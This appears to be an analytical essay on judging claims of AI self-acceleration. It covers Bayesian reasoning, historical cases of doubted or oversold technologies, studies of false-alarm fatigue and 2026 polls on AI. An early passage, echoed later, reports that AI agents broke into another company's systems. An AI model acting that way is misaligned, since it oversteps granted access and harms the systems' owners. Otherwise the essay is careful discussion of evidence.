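A warning from someone who gains by it is weak evidence, but not worthless. Suppose the earlier reader, who puts the chance that AI is speeding up its own development at 10 percent, thinks a company would announce such a speed-up with 90 percent probability if it were real and 60 percent if it were not. The announcement should raise her estimate only to about 14 percent. If she thought the company would make the announcement regardless, it should not change her estimate at all.

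Readers who dismiss a company's warnings as marketing assume that it gains by exaggerating, but whether it does depends on the document. Faster progress is good news in a pitch to investors, while in a safety report it can bring the company closer to a threshold at which it has promised stricter precautions. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, the opposite of what those readers would expect. Claims therefore deserve more weight when they go against what the speaker would like that particular audience to believe.

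By that standard, some of the most informative statements of 2026 were embarrassing ones. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed it to legal and political trouble. The admission deserves somewhat less credit than a fully voluntary one, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. OpenAI also published figures suggesting that its models could reliably handle only short research tasks, which does not help it sell automated research. Those figures also deserve to be taken seriously, as evidence against a very fast acceleration.

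Resignations such as Jacob Coxon's involve a greater personal sacrifice than public statements alone, but readers can easily overrate them because newspapers report the one person who leaves and not the thousands who stay. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning in alarm in a given year even if nothing unusual is happening. There is then a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will resign in alarm that year. The public can therefore learn little about the evidence inside the company from a single resignation, but could learn more from a sharp rise in the number of resignations.

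When well-known experts sign a joint warning, they add their judgement but no new independent measurements. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported on a paper whose authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, an Anthropic co-founder and Geoffrey Hinton. They described a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, so his warning is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. But the paper relied partly on evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was taking over more of their research.

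Olson's article could also lead readers into either error. It says near the top that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, and a reader who stopped there would have been too sure that one was coming. Further down, under the label "Reality check", it says that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, and lists obstacles such as limited computing power and slow training runs. A reader who remembered only that section could have dismissed the whole subject as speculation and missed the reports of automation already coming from the companies.

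Many well-informed people seem to have given too little weight to warnings from AI company employees. thezvi was struck by how many of them changed their minds after METR's November report, when employees with access to the same kind of information had been saying for months that the situation was serious. He thought they should have guessed that the employees were reacting to evidence. That is too hard on them, since until METR's visit nobody outside the companies could tell whether an employee was frightened or promoting the company. But their change of mind does suggest that they had almost entirely dismissed the warnings, when a company's interest in being believed is only a reason to discount them somewhat.

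## Earlier technological revolutions, failed predictions and reasonable doubt

People who dismiss warnings of an intelligence explosion often say they have heard such predictions before. Those who issue the warnings often reply that experts once called flying machines impossible. History supports both sides, since some transformations came when few people expected them and others did not arrive when well-informed people had promised they would.

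| Case | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | Leading economists thought growth would eventually stop | Growth continued and later sped up |
| Powered flight, 1903 | Many editors and scientists thought it impossible or remote | The Wright brothers flew that December |
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | Ernest Rutherford called hopes of atomic power "moonshine" | A reactor ran in 1942 |
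| The internet, 1995 | Investors were keen, but some experienced users were scornful | It changed shops, newspapers and offices |
| Human-level AI, 1965 | Herbert Simon expected it within 20 years | It had not come by 1985 |
| Nuclear electricity, 1954 | Lewis Strauss expected it to be "too cheap to meter" | Nuclear power came, but it was not that cheap |

### The Industrial Revolution

People living through the early Industrial Revolution could hardly have noticed it from the growth in average British income. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that income per head grew by about 0.35 percent a year between 1780 and 1801, and by about 0.5 percent a year over the next three decades, a total rise of only about 16 percent in those thirty years. Bad harvests had a far more obvious effect, since the price of wheat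 more than doubled between 1798 and 1801.

One industry can boom while the economy as a whole barely grows. Suppose cotton makes up 5 percent of an economy and grows by 7 percent a year, while everything else stands still. The whole economy then grows by 0.35 percent in the first year. A cotton merchant would notice rapid growth that would hardly show in national statistics, had anyone compiled them.

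Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of their time, all thought that economic growth would sooner or later reach a limit, largely because good land was scarce. The historian E. A. Wrigley argues in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that this was sensible reasoning about an economy that got most of its energy and materials from plants and animals. The economists had not grasped how far coal would lift that limit.

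But some people did notice. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking textile frames punishable by death. Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that he had been mistaken and that machines could seriously harm workers. Thomas Carlyle's essay *Signs of the Times* (1829) called the period the "Age of Machinery".

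These people saw what machines were doing to particular trades and habits, and some of them saw it early. They could not have known that small yearly gains would keep compounding for two centuries. A programmer in 2026 is in a similar position to the Luddites, because she can see that her trade has changed but cannot tell how far the change will go.

### The Wright brothers

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River at launch. Two days later, and 69 days before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew, the *New York Times* published an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The newspaper reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight, mathematicians and mechanics might manage a flying machine in one million to ten million years.

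The figure was a sarcastic comparison with evolution, though some people quote it as a calculated forecast. But the editorial was serious in suggesting that the effort might be better spent on something else. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* acknowledges that Langley's machine was a fiasco. The editorial's mistake was to treat one inventor's failure as evidence about all inventors.

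Scientists had encouraged this view. According to Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb considered it proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. In October 1903 he added that a flying machine could never stop safely, because it would fall as soon as it slowed down. Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, thinks that few members of the public read such articles, but that editors did and then refused to print reports of something they believed was impossible.

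Much of the popular story that the press ignored the Wrights comes from Kelly's account, which is partly wrong. He claims that the first magazine editor to recognise the flight was Amos Root, who published *Gleanings in Bee Culture* and wrote about the flight in March 1904. *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025) reproduces several earlier reports. *Scientific American* described "a successful experiment" on 26 December 1903, nine days after the flight, and *Harper's Weekly* and *Collier's* followed in January.

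Most early reports of the Wright brothers' first powered flights were wrong. They described the machine rolling off a high sand dune and flying three miles. It had started from level ground, and its longest flight that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes the *Virginian-Pilot*, which reported that the inventor cried "Eureka" after a graceful landing. A careful reader who noticed the absurd details had some reason to doubt the rest.

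The Wrights then improved their machine in a cow pasture eight miles from their home in Dayton, Ohio, beside a road and a tram line. In 1904 they invited the newspapers of Dayton and Cincinnati to watch. About a dozen reporters came, but the engine misfired and the machine covered only about sixty feet. One or two came back the next day, when the engine was still failing, and none returned after that. In September Wilbur flew the first full circle, and in October 1905 he flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far as the brothers' longest flight less than two years earlier.

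Dan Kumler, then city editor of the *Dayton Daily News*, told Kelly that tram passengers who had seen the flights would come in and ask why the paper had not mentioned them. "We just didn't believe it," he said. Another local editor often rode home with the brothers and felt sorry for them. When one of his colleagues asked Wilbur for news, Wilbur said that they had steered the machine in a circle. The journalist saw no story in this because an airship had already circled the Eiffel Tower, and he did not see the difference between a powered balloon and a heavier-than-air machine. Kelly admits that he too had read about the flights as a young reporter nearby, and had not checked the reports because he thought he knew better.

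The Wright brothers were also partly responsible for the doubts about their flights. East Carolina University says they deliberately avoided the press and photographers in 1904 and 1905 because they feared someone would copy their controls. Kelly denies that they were secretive, but he was their authorised biographer. He gives good evidence that they flew in plain view, though he also reports that they asked visitors not to take pictures. They did not fly in 1906 or 1907, and according to Science 2.0, they refused to show anyone the machine without a signed contract.

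People who doubted the Wright brothers' early flights had a reasonable argument. Scientific American explained in 1906 that many people found it incredible that a flying machine could operate for nearly six months near a large city without the fact becoming generally known. The argument failed because newspaper editors reasoned the same way. They took the lack of press coverage as a reason to ignore witnesses, which kept the flights out of the papers.

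General disbelief ended in 1908, more than four years after the first flight. In May, reporters from New York, Washington, Chicago and London went to the North Carolina coast to watch test flights, and in August Wilbur Wright flew before crowds in France. For most of the time since the first flight, anyone willing to travel to Dayton and talk to the neighbours could have found the evidence.

### Nuclear energy, first underrated and then oversold

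Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the speech, says he warned people who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

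Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the longer version from *The Times*, in which he was discussing atoms hit by a beam of protons. A single hit could release more energy than the proton had brought, but on average the process would use more energy than it produced. This is still correct. A chain reaction instead uses neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus easily. The *Nature* report even calls the neutron a very powerful weapon of research a few sentences before the "moonshine" remark.

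The qualification disappeared within two days. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable printed in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times under the words "A theory exploded", told readers that experiments had proved that the hope of releasing atomic energy was moonshine. Rutherford's biographer John Campbell complains in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that such quotations "alter with time and country".

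The historian John Jenkin suggests, as Backreaction reports, that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release atomic energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. This is hard to test because it concerns what Rutherford chose not to say. He also had a simpler motive, since newspapers had been exaggerating his work. The New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921) reported that the physicist Owen Richardson had spoken of "illimitable" power if anyone could learn to intensify and control atomic energy. After Rutherford's colleagues split the atom with protons in 1932, one British newspaper announced that mankind's electrical power might be multiplied 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*.

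The public had heard of atomic energy long before it was possible, but had no way to tell when the claims had become credible, and at first even the leading physicists disagreed about that. Chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons in December 1938. In early 1939, by Szilard's recollection, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called it a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Fermi wanted to play the danger down until there was proof, while Szilard wanted to take precautions at once. A more accurate probability would not have settled their disagreement, because they weighed the consequences differently. Fermi started the first reactor less than four years later.

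The evidence then became harder to see, because American physicists agreed to stop publishing their results. They were already doing so in May 1940, when the *New York Times* described uranium on its front page as a vast new source of power. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from the foreign journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Few members of the public could have guessed the reason, because they did not know which papers to expect.

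In September 1954, nine years after the first atomic bombs, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". This became one of the best-known failed promises about technology. His defenders have said that he meant fusion, which was then secret, but he did not mention it in the speech. Nuclear reactors did get built, and they now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. But they did not make it too cheap to meter, because the reactors and the wires that carry electricity to houses are expensive, even though the fuel is cheap.

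### The record of AI predictions

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took nearly forty years to come true. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said it had misquoted him.

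A few famous mistakes don't show how good AI forecasts are in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied so widely that gaps of fifty years were common, but many clustered between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already proved wrong showed a similar pattern. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The predictions didn't fit it, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's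 expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than amateurs, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

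Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic. They may have known more, or they may have entered the field because they were optimistic. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but he still sees a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others".

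A forecast can be reasonable even if its date keeps receding. If you roll a twenty-sided die once a year until it shows a one, the expected wait is twenty years at the start and still twenty years after nineteen failures. Similarly, a forecaster who thought that AI depended on an unpredictable discovery, with a 5 percent chance each year, could honestly say "about twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. But on those odds, sixty years without the discovery would have had only about a 5 percent chance, so the early forecasters were probably too optimistic, even if they were consistent.

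Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason to expect clever people to forecast poorly. Experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are better at predicting "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, than at predicting progress that depends on insight, such as solving an open mathematical problem.

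This record is a good reason to distrust any precise date for an intelligence explosion, including Good's guess of 1978. It is not evidence for a late date over an early one, and Armstrong and Sotala recommend only more uncertainty. It also has little bearing on METR's claim that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, because METR was measuring something that had already happened. Measurements can also be wrong, but for different reasons than forecasts.

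### Doubts about the internet

Some of the doubters in the 1990s knew the internet very well. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become famous for tracking a hacker through computer networks, had been online for two decades when he wrote *The Internet? Bah!* for *Newsweek* in February 1995. He didn't believe people would buy books and newspapers over the internet, or that online shopping would replace the local mall. That December, Robert Metcalfe, who had helped to invent the Ethernet networking system, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended a copy of his column and ate it in front of an audience. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

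Stoll's description of the internet in 1995 was mostly accurate. He complained that a search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar returned a mass of useless files, and that there was no trustworthy way to send money. But he mistakenly treated these problems as permanent when people were already being paid to solve them. He knew from long experience as a user what the internet could do, but not how fast it was changing.

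Enthusiasts were often wrong as well. Investors overpaid for internet companies, and the NASDAQ share index fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Sceptics were right to doubt those share prices in 1999, but the crash did not mean that the internet was a fad. Whether a technology will matter, when it will matter and who will profit from it are separate questions, so a sceptic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

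### How famous anecdotes mislead

People usually remember scornful remarks about an invention only if it later succeeds. Before the Wrights left for Kitty Hawk, one of their neighbours said that people would fly when they discovered perpetual motion. His remark is remembered because people did learn to fly, though he was right to doubt perpetual motion.

Kelly writes that the US War Department had received so many proposals for flying machines and perpetual-motion machines that it answered them, including the Wrights' proposal, with form letters. The form letter was the right answer to almost everyone else who received one, although the episode is now a standard example of official stupidity.

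Suppose that inventors and companies announce 100 revolutions, of which five are real. A sceptic who dismisses them all is right 95 times. A writer can make him look hopeless by quoting him only on the five real ones, or make enthusiasts look just as hopeless by quoting five of them on failures, and every quotation could be accurate. To learn how reliable sceptics are, a reader would need a list of all 100 announcements, and no such list exists.

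Collections of failed forecasts are biased samples. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 forecasters, all but one of whom expected AI or automation too soon. The page describes itself as a curated sample, not a census, so the proportion doesn't show how often forecasters are right. Collecting missed deadlines also favours predictions that were too early, because a forecast of "by 2020" can already have failed, while "not for a century" can't yet have failed and "never" sets no deadline. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases more closely and includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside the hopes of its founders, but five famous predictions are still an unrepresentative sample.

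Some of the best anecdotes about failed predictions may be untrue. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of his saying it. Armstrong and Sotala introduce their classification of predictions with the story of a Boeing engineer who declared that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that held ten people, but they don't name the engineer or give a source.

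### When doubt is reasonable

A reader who hears that AI has begun to speed up its own development can start with the base rate, the proportion of such announcements that turn out to be true. Without better information, she might put it at 5 percent, as in the example of the 100 revolutions. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a ratio:

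new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Now an AI company warns that its research is accelerating. If she thinks, as in the earlier example of a company's announcement, that the company is 1.5 times as likely to give this warning when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7 percent. She is right to raise her estimate only slightly.

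Suppose instead that an outside team with no stake in the answer gets access to the company's records and finds an acceleration. She thinks that the team would find one 80 percent of the time if it were there and 10 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 8, which takes her from 5 percent to about 30 percent. Different starting points give different results:

| Evidence | Base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
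|---|---|---|---|
| Company's warning only | 1.5% | 7% | 27% |
| Independent measurement only | 7% | 30% | 67% |
| Both | 11% | 39% | 75% |
| Both, and a second independent measurement | 49% | 83% | 96% |

Two reasonable people can read the same evidence and reach probabilities of 11 and 75 percent because they started from different base rates. There is no neutral way to choose a base rate. An intelligence explosion belongs with the many announced revolutions that never came, but also with technologies that already work and are improving quickly, which succeed more often. People who disagree about the base rate should still raise their odds by the same factor when a good measurement arrives, and their estimates should converge as such measurements accumulate.

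The last row assumes that the second team could have discovered an error in the first team's work. If both teams relied on figures from the same company, an error in those figures would mislead them both, and the second result should get a much smaller ratio. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls between the two kinds of evidence in the example, because METR was independent but most of its data came from Anthropic. The assessment measured whether progress had sped up. Someone who wants to know whether the speed-up will sustain itself should use a lower ratio, since a temporary acceleration would have produced much the same measurement.

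The Wright brothers' claim went through both stages. In February 1906 the *New York Herald* called them either fliers or liars and wrote, "It is difficult to fly. It is easy to say, 'We have flown.'" That was fair, since the brothers were trying to sell their machine, but an outsider had already checked their claim. In December 1905 an American member of the French Aero Club had asked his relatives in Ohio to investigate, and Henry Weaver, a businessman who had never heard of the Wrights, went to Dayton. He questioned a banker's family and the farmer next to the field, who had seen the machine go round and round until he thought it would never stop. Weaver was convinced within a day or so.

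Most of the Aero Club still didn't believe that the Wright brothers had flown, even after hearing a letter from a disinterested man who had interviewed several witnesses. Kelly says that many members didn't want to believe it because they hoped a Frenchman would fly first. Their doubt had been reasonable when the only evidence was the brothers' word. After the letter, they needed to explain why all the witnesses would lie, and apparently they had no explanation.

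The War Department made a different mistake when it failed to check the Wrights' claim, since a claim can be worth checking even if it is probably false. In late 1905 it told the Wrights that it would take no action until a machine had shown in actual operation that it could fly horizontally and carry an operator. This was a good test, and the Wrights had already passed it many times, but the department sent nobody to look. In 1908 it agreed to pay $25,000 for an aeroplane. Suppose that learning two years earlier that the claim was true would have been worth another $25,000. Even if officials had given the claim only a one in a hundred chance, a trip to Ohio would have been worth up to $250, far more than the train fare.

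### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Each failed prediction may also make people less willing to heed the next one. There is little evidence on whether this happens with AI, but researchers have studied it for tornadoes. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area and period they cover. The Joplin residents who waited for a second sign before taking shelter had heard many false alarms.

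*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, adjusting for other differences such as storm strength. More people died where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and a similar rise in injuries. The study's great advantage is that it counts real deaths, but it does not record what the victims had heard or thought. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the adjustment missed.

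*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, suggests instead that false alarms may not make people ignore warnings. The researchers surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms in their county. The actual share also didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they did. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died.

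Other results fall between these. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), also found that people's impressions of false alarms did not match their county's record, yet those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Perhaps people pick up caution or complacency from their neighbours without keeping count. Together, the studies make it plausible that false alarms reduce people's response to warnings, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and people clearly do not stop listening after a few mistakes.

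Some loss of response is also rational under Bayes' rule. If three in four warnings are false, a warning means a 25 percent chance of a tornado somewhere in the area, and a resident who once assumed 90 percent should become less alarmed. She should still take shelter, because spending a few minutes in the basement is only a small inconvenience.

Forecasters may be able to keep people's trust by giving probabilities, without issuing fewer warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave participants forecasts and advice, then had them decide each night whether to salt the roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.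 Simon and Minsky gave a deadline but no probability, so when it passed, readers could only conclude that the prediction was wrong. METR wrote that Anthropic's speed-up was about twofold but that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, so a figure of 1.4 would give readers no reason to ignore its next measurement.

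## What the public had registered by late 2026

Polls show that the public was still paying attention to AI by 2026, despite decades of failed predictions about it. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about half had been more concerned than excited about it since 2023. It is harder to tell whether they had noticed that progress was speeding up, or that AI was part of the reason, because pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI.

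### Awareness of the pace

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 69 percent of respondents had followed the calls for a slowdown, so the warnings had reached far beyond the specialists who usually discuss them.

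Six months earlier, 51 percent of 1,397 adults surveyed by telephone had said AI was developing faster than they expected, 38 percent had said about as expected and 8 percent had said slower, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Neither question measures acceleration. People who say "too fast" are comparing AI's speed with the speed they would like, so they could give the same answer every year even if the pace never changed. People who say "faster than I expected" are comparing it with their own forecast, and exponential growth bias can make that forecast too low even when growth is steady. The 51 percent figure is therefore about equally likely with or without an acceleration.

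The answers also seem to depend little on people's own experience of AI. In the March poll, 64 percent of Generation Z adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29 percent of baby boomers. Yet 54 percent of each generation said the pace had been faster than they expected. If people had been judging by what they had seen AI do, the two generations would probably have answered differently.

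Party loyalty makes more difference than age to whether people think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats thought so, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Both groups have the same chatbots, so the gap can't come from the products. Some of it may reflect what people think of President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* includes Associated Press interviews with some of the respondents. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, said of AI that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". She was probably talking about momentum in general, since she began the sentence with "like everything else", even though the remark sounds like a description of self-reinforcing progress. She also said the speed didn't bother her.

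### Concern over time

Polls that repeat a question show whether opinion changed as AI advanced. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures up to 2025 come from Pew Research Center (2025). The latest figures, from a survey of 3,488 adults, come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an Our World in Data article.

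| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI jumped by 14 percentage points in the first months after ChatGPT's release, then stayed almost level for three years, even as reasoning models and coding agents arrived and progress at Anthropic began to speed up. If concern followed AI's capabilities, it should have kept rising. But Pew's question may miss some of the change, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

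YouGov found similar stability when it let members of its opt-in online panel pick several words for how they felt about advances in AI. In early March 2025, 54 percent of 1,132 adults said they were cautious and 47 percent concerned (YouGov, 2025). About a year later, the percentages were the same among 1,099 adults (YouGov, 2026). The share who called themselves sceptical fell from 44 to 38 percent, a drop just too large for sampling error to explain. Even if the drop is real, its meaning is unclear, because people can be sceptical about whether AI works or about whether it does any good.

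Answers to another repeated question did change. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, the figure was 55 percent. Faster progress could explain the increase, but so could many other things, including news about jobs.

This figure hardly changed through the events of that summer and early autumn, from the Hugging Face break-in to Amodei's essay. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release under the same title, put it at 53 percent in late September. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports a sample of 1,202 adults, reached between 24 and 27 September. A few days earlier, YouGov had published results under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*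 (2026). Both findings can be right if people had become more worried about AI's risks to the world without expecting more harm to their own daily lives.

The wish for caution was not new either. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025, seven months before the break-in, in which eight in ten registered voters favored developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. People were already uneasy, so the September polls don't show a sudden awakening.

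### Outside the United States

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. Americans and South Koreans have access to the same frontier models, so a country's level of concern is a poor measure of how much AI progress its people have noticed.

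In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults. Respondents chose between safety and economic opportunity in six policy areas, including independent oversight, copyright and access to health data. They preferred safety in all six, by between three to one and seven to one. This is strong evidence that the British want regulation. But people can want rules for AI because of its effects on children or privacy, whether or not it is improving quickly.

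### How the wording changes the answer

Max Roser compared five American surveys with randomly recruited participants. In every one, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the margin depended heavily on the question. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and only 9 percent were positive. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in its question about harm and good, and 34 percent were positive. Evidently, some people who lean towards optimism choose a middle answer when they can.

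Roser left out polls of people who had signed themselves up, because these can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3 percent when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. This is a reason to treat YouGov's exact percentages with caution and not to compare them with other pollsters' figures, though careful weighting can correct some of the error. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll published in May. The gap between that figure and AP-NORC's 64 percent in September could easily come from the two pollsters' methods rather than from a fall in concern over the summer.

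Wording has an even bigger effect on questions about halting AI development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults to rate several policies separately. The consultancy ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI. *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026.

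| Survey | What people could answer | Support for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose each policy separately | Just under two thirds |
| Politico, as reported by The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause, continue or don't know | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four options, including slowing down | 30% |

The highest figure in the table is also the oldest, from before the warnings of 2026. The later figures are probably lower because many people will accept a pause if it is the only cautious option offered, but would rather slow AI down. Support for a pause is less likely to have halved while the heads of AI companies were calling for restraint. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to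 slow development but not stop it.

In the autumn, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38 percent of respondents said they were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but the question gives no date or probability, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. Somebody who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned. The Politico poll offered respondents degrees of risk instead. The Blaze reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

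### Agreeing with statements that conflict

In late October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely they thought several possible futures were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the share who called each one somewhat or very likely:

| Statement about the future | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
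| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

Since 61 and 63 add up to 124, at least 24 percent of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced to control. These beliefs are hard to combine, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because people already fail to control things less intelligent than themselves, such as computer viruses. Someone who gave each future a 40 percent chance might also call both "somewhat likely" without being confused.

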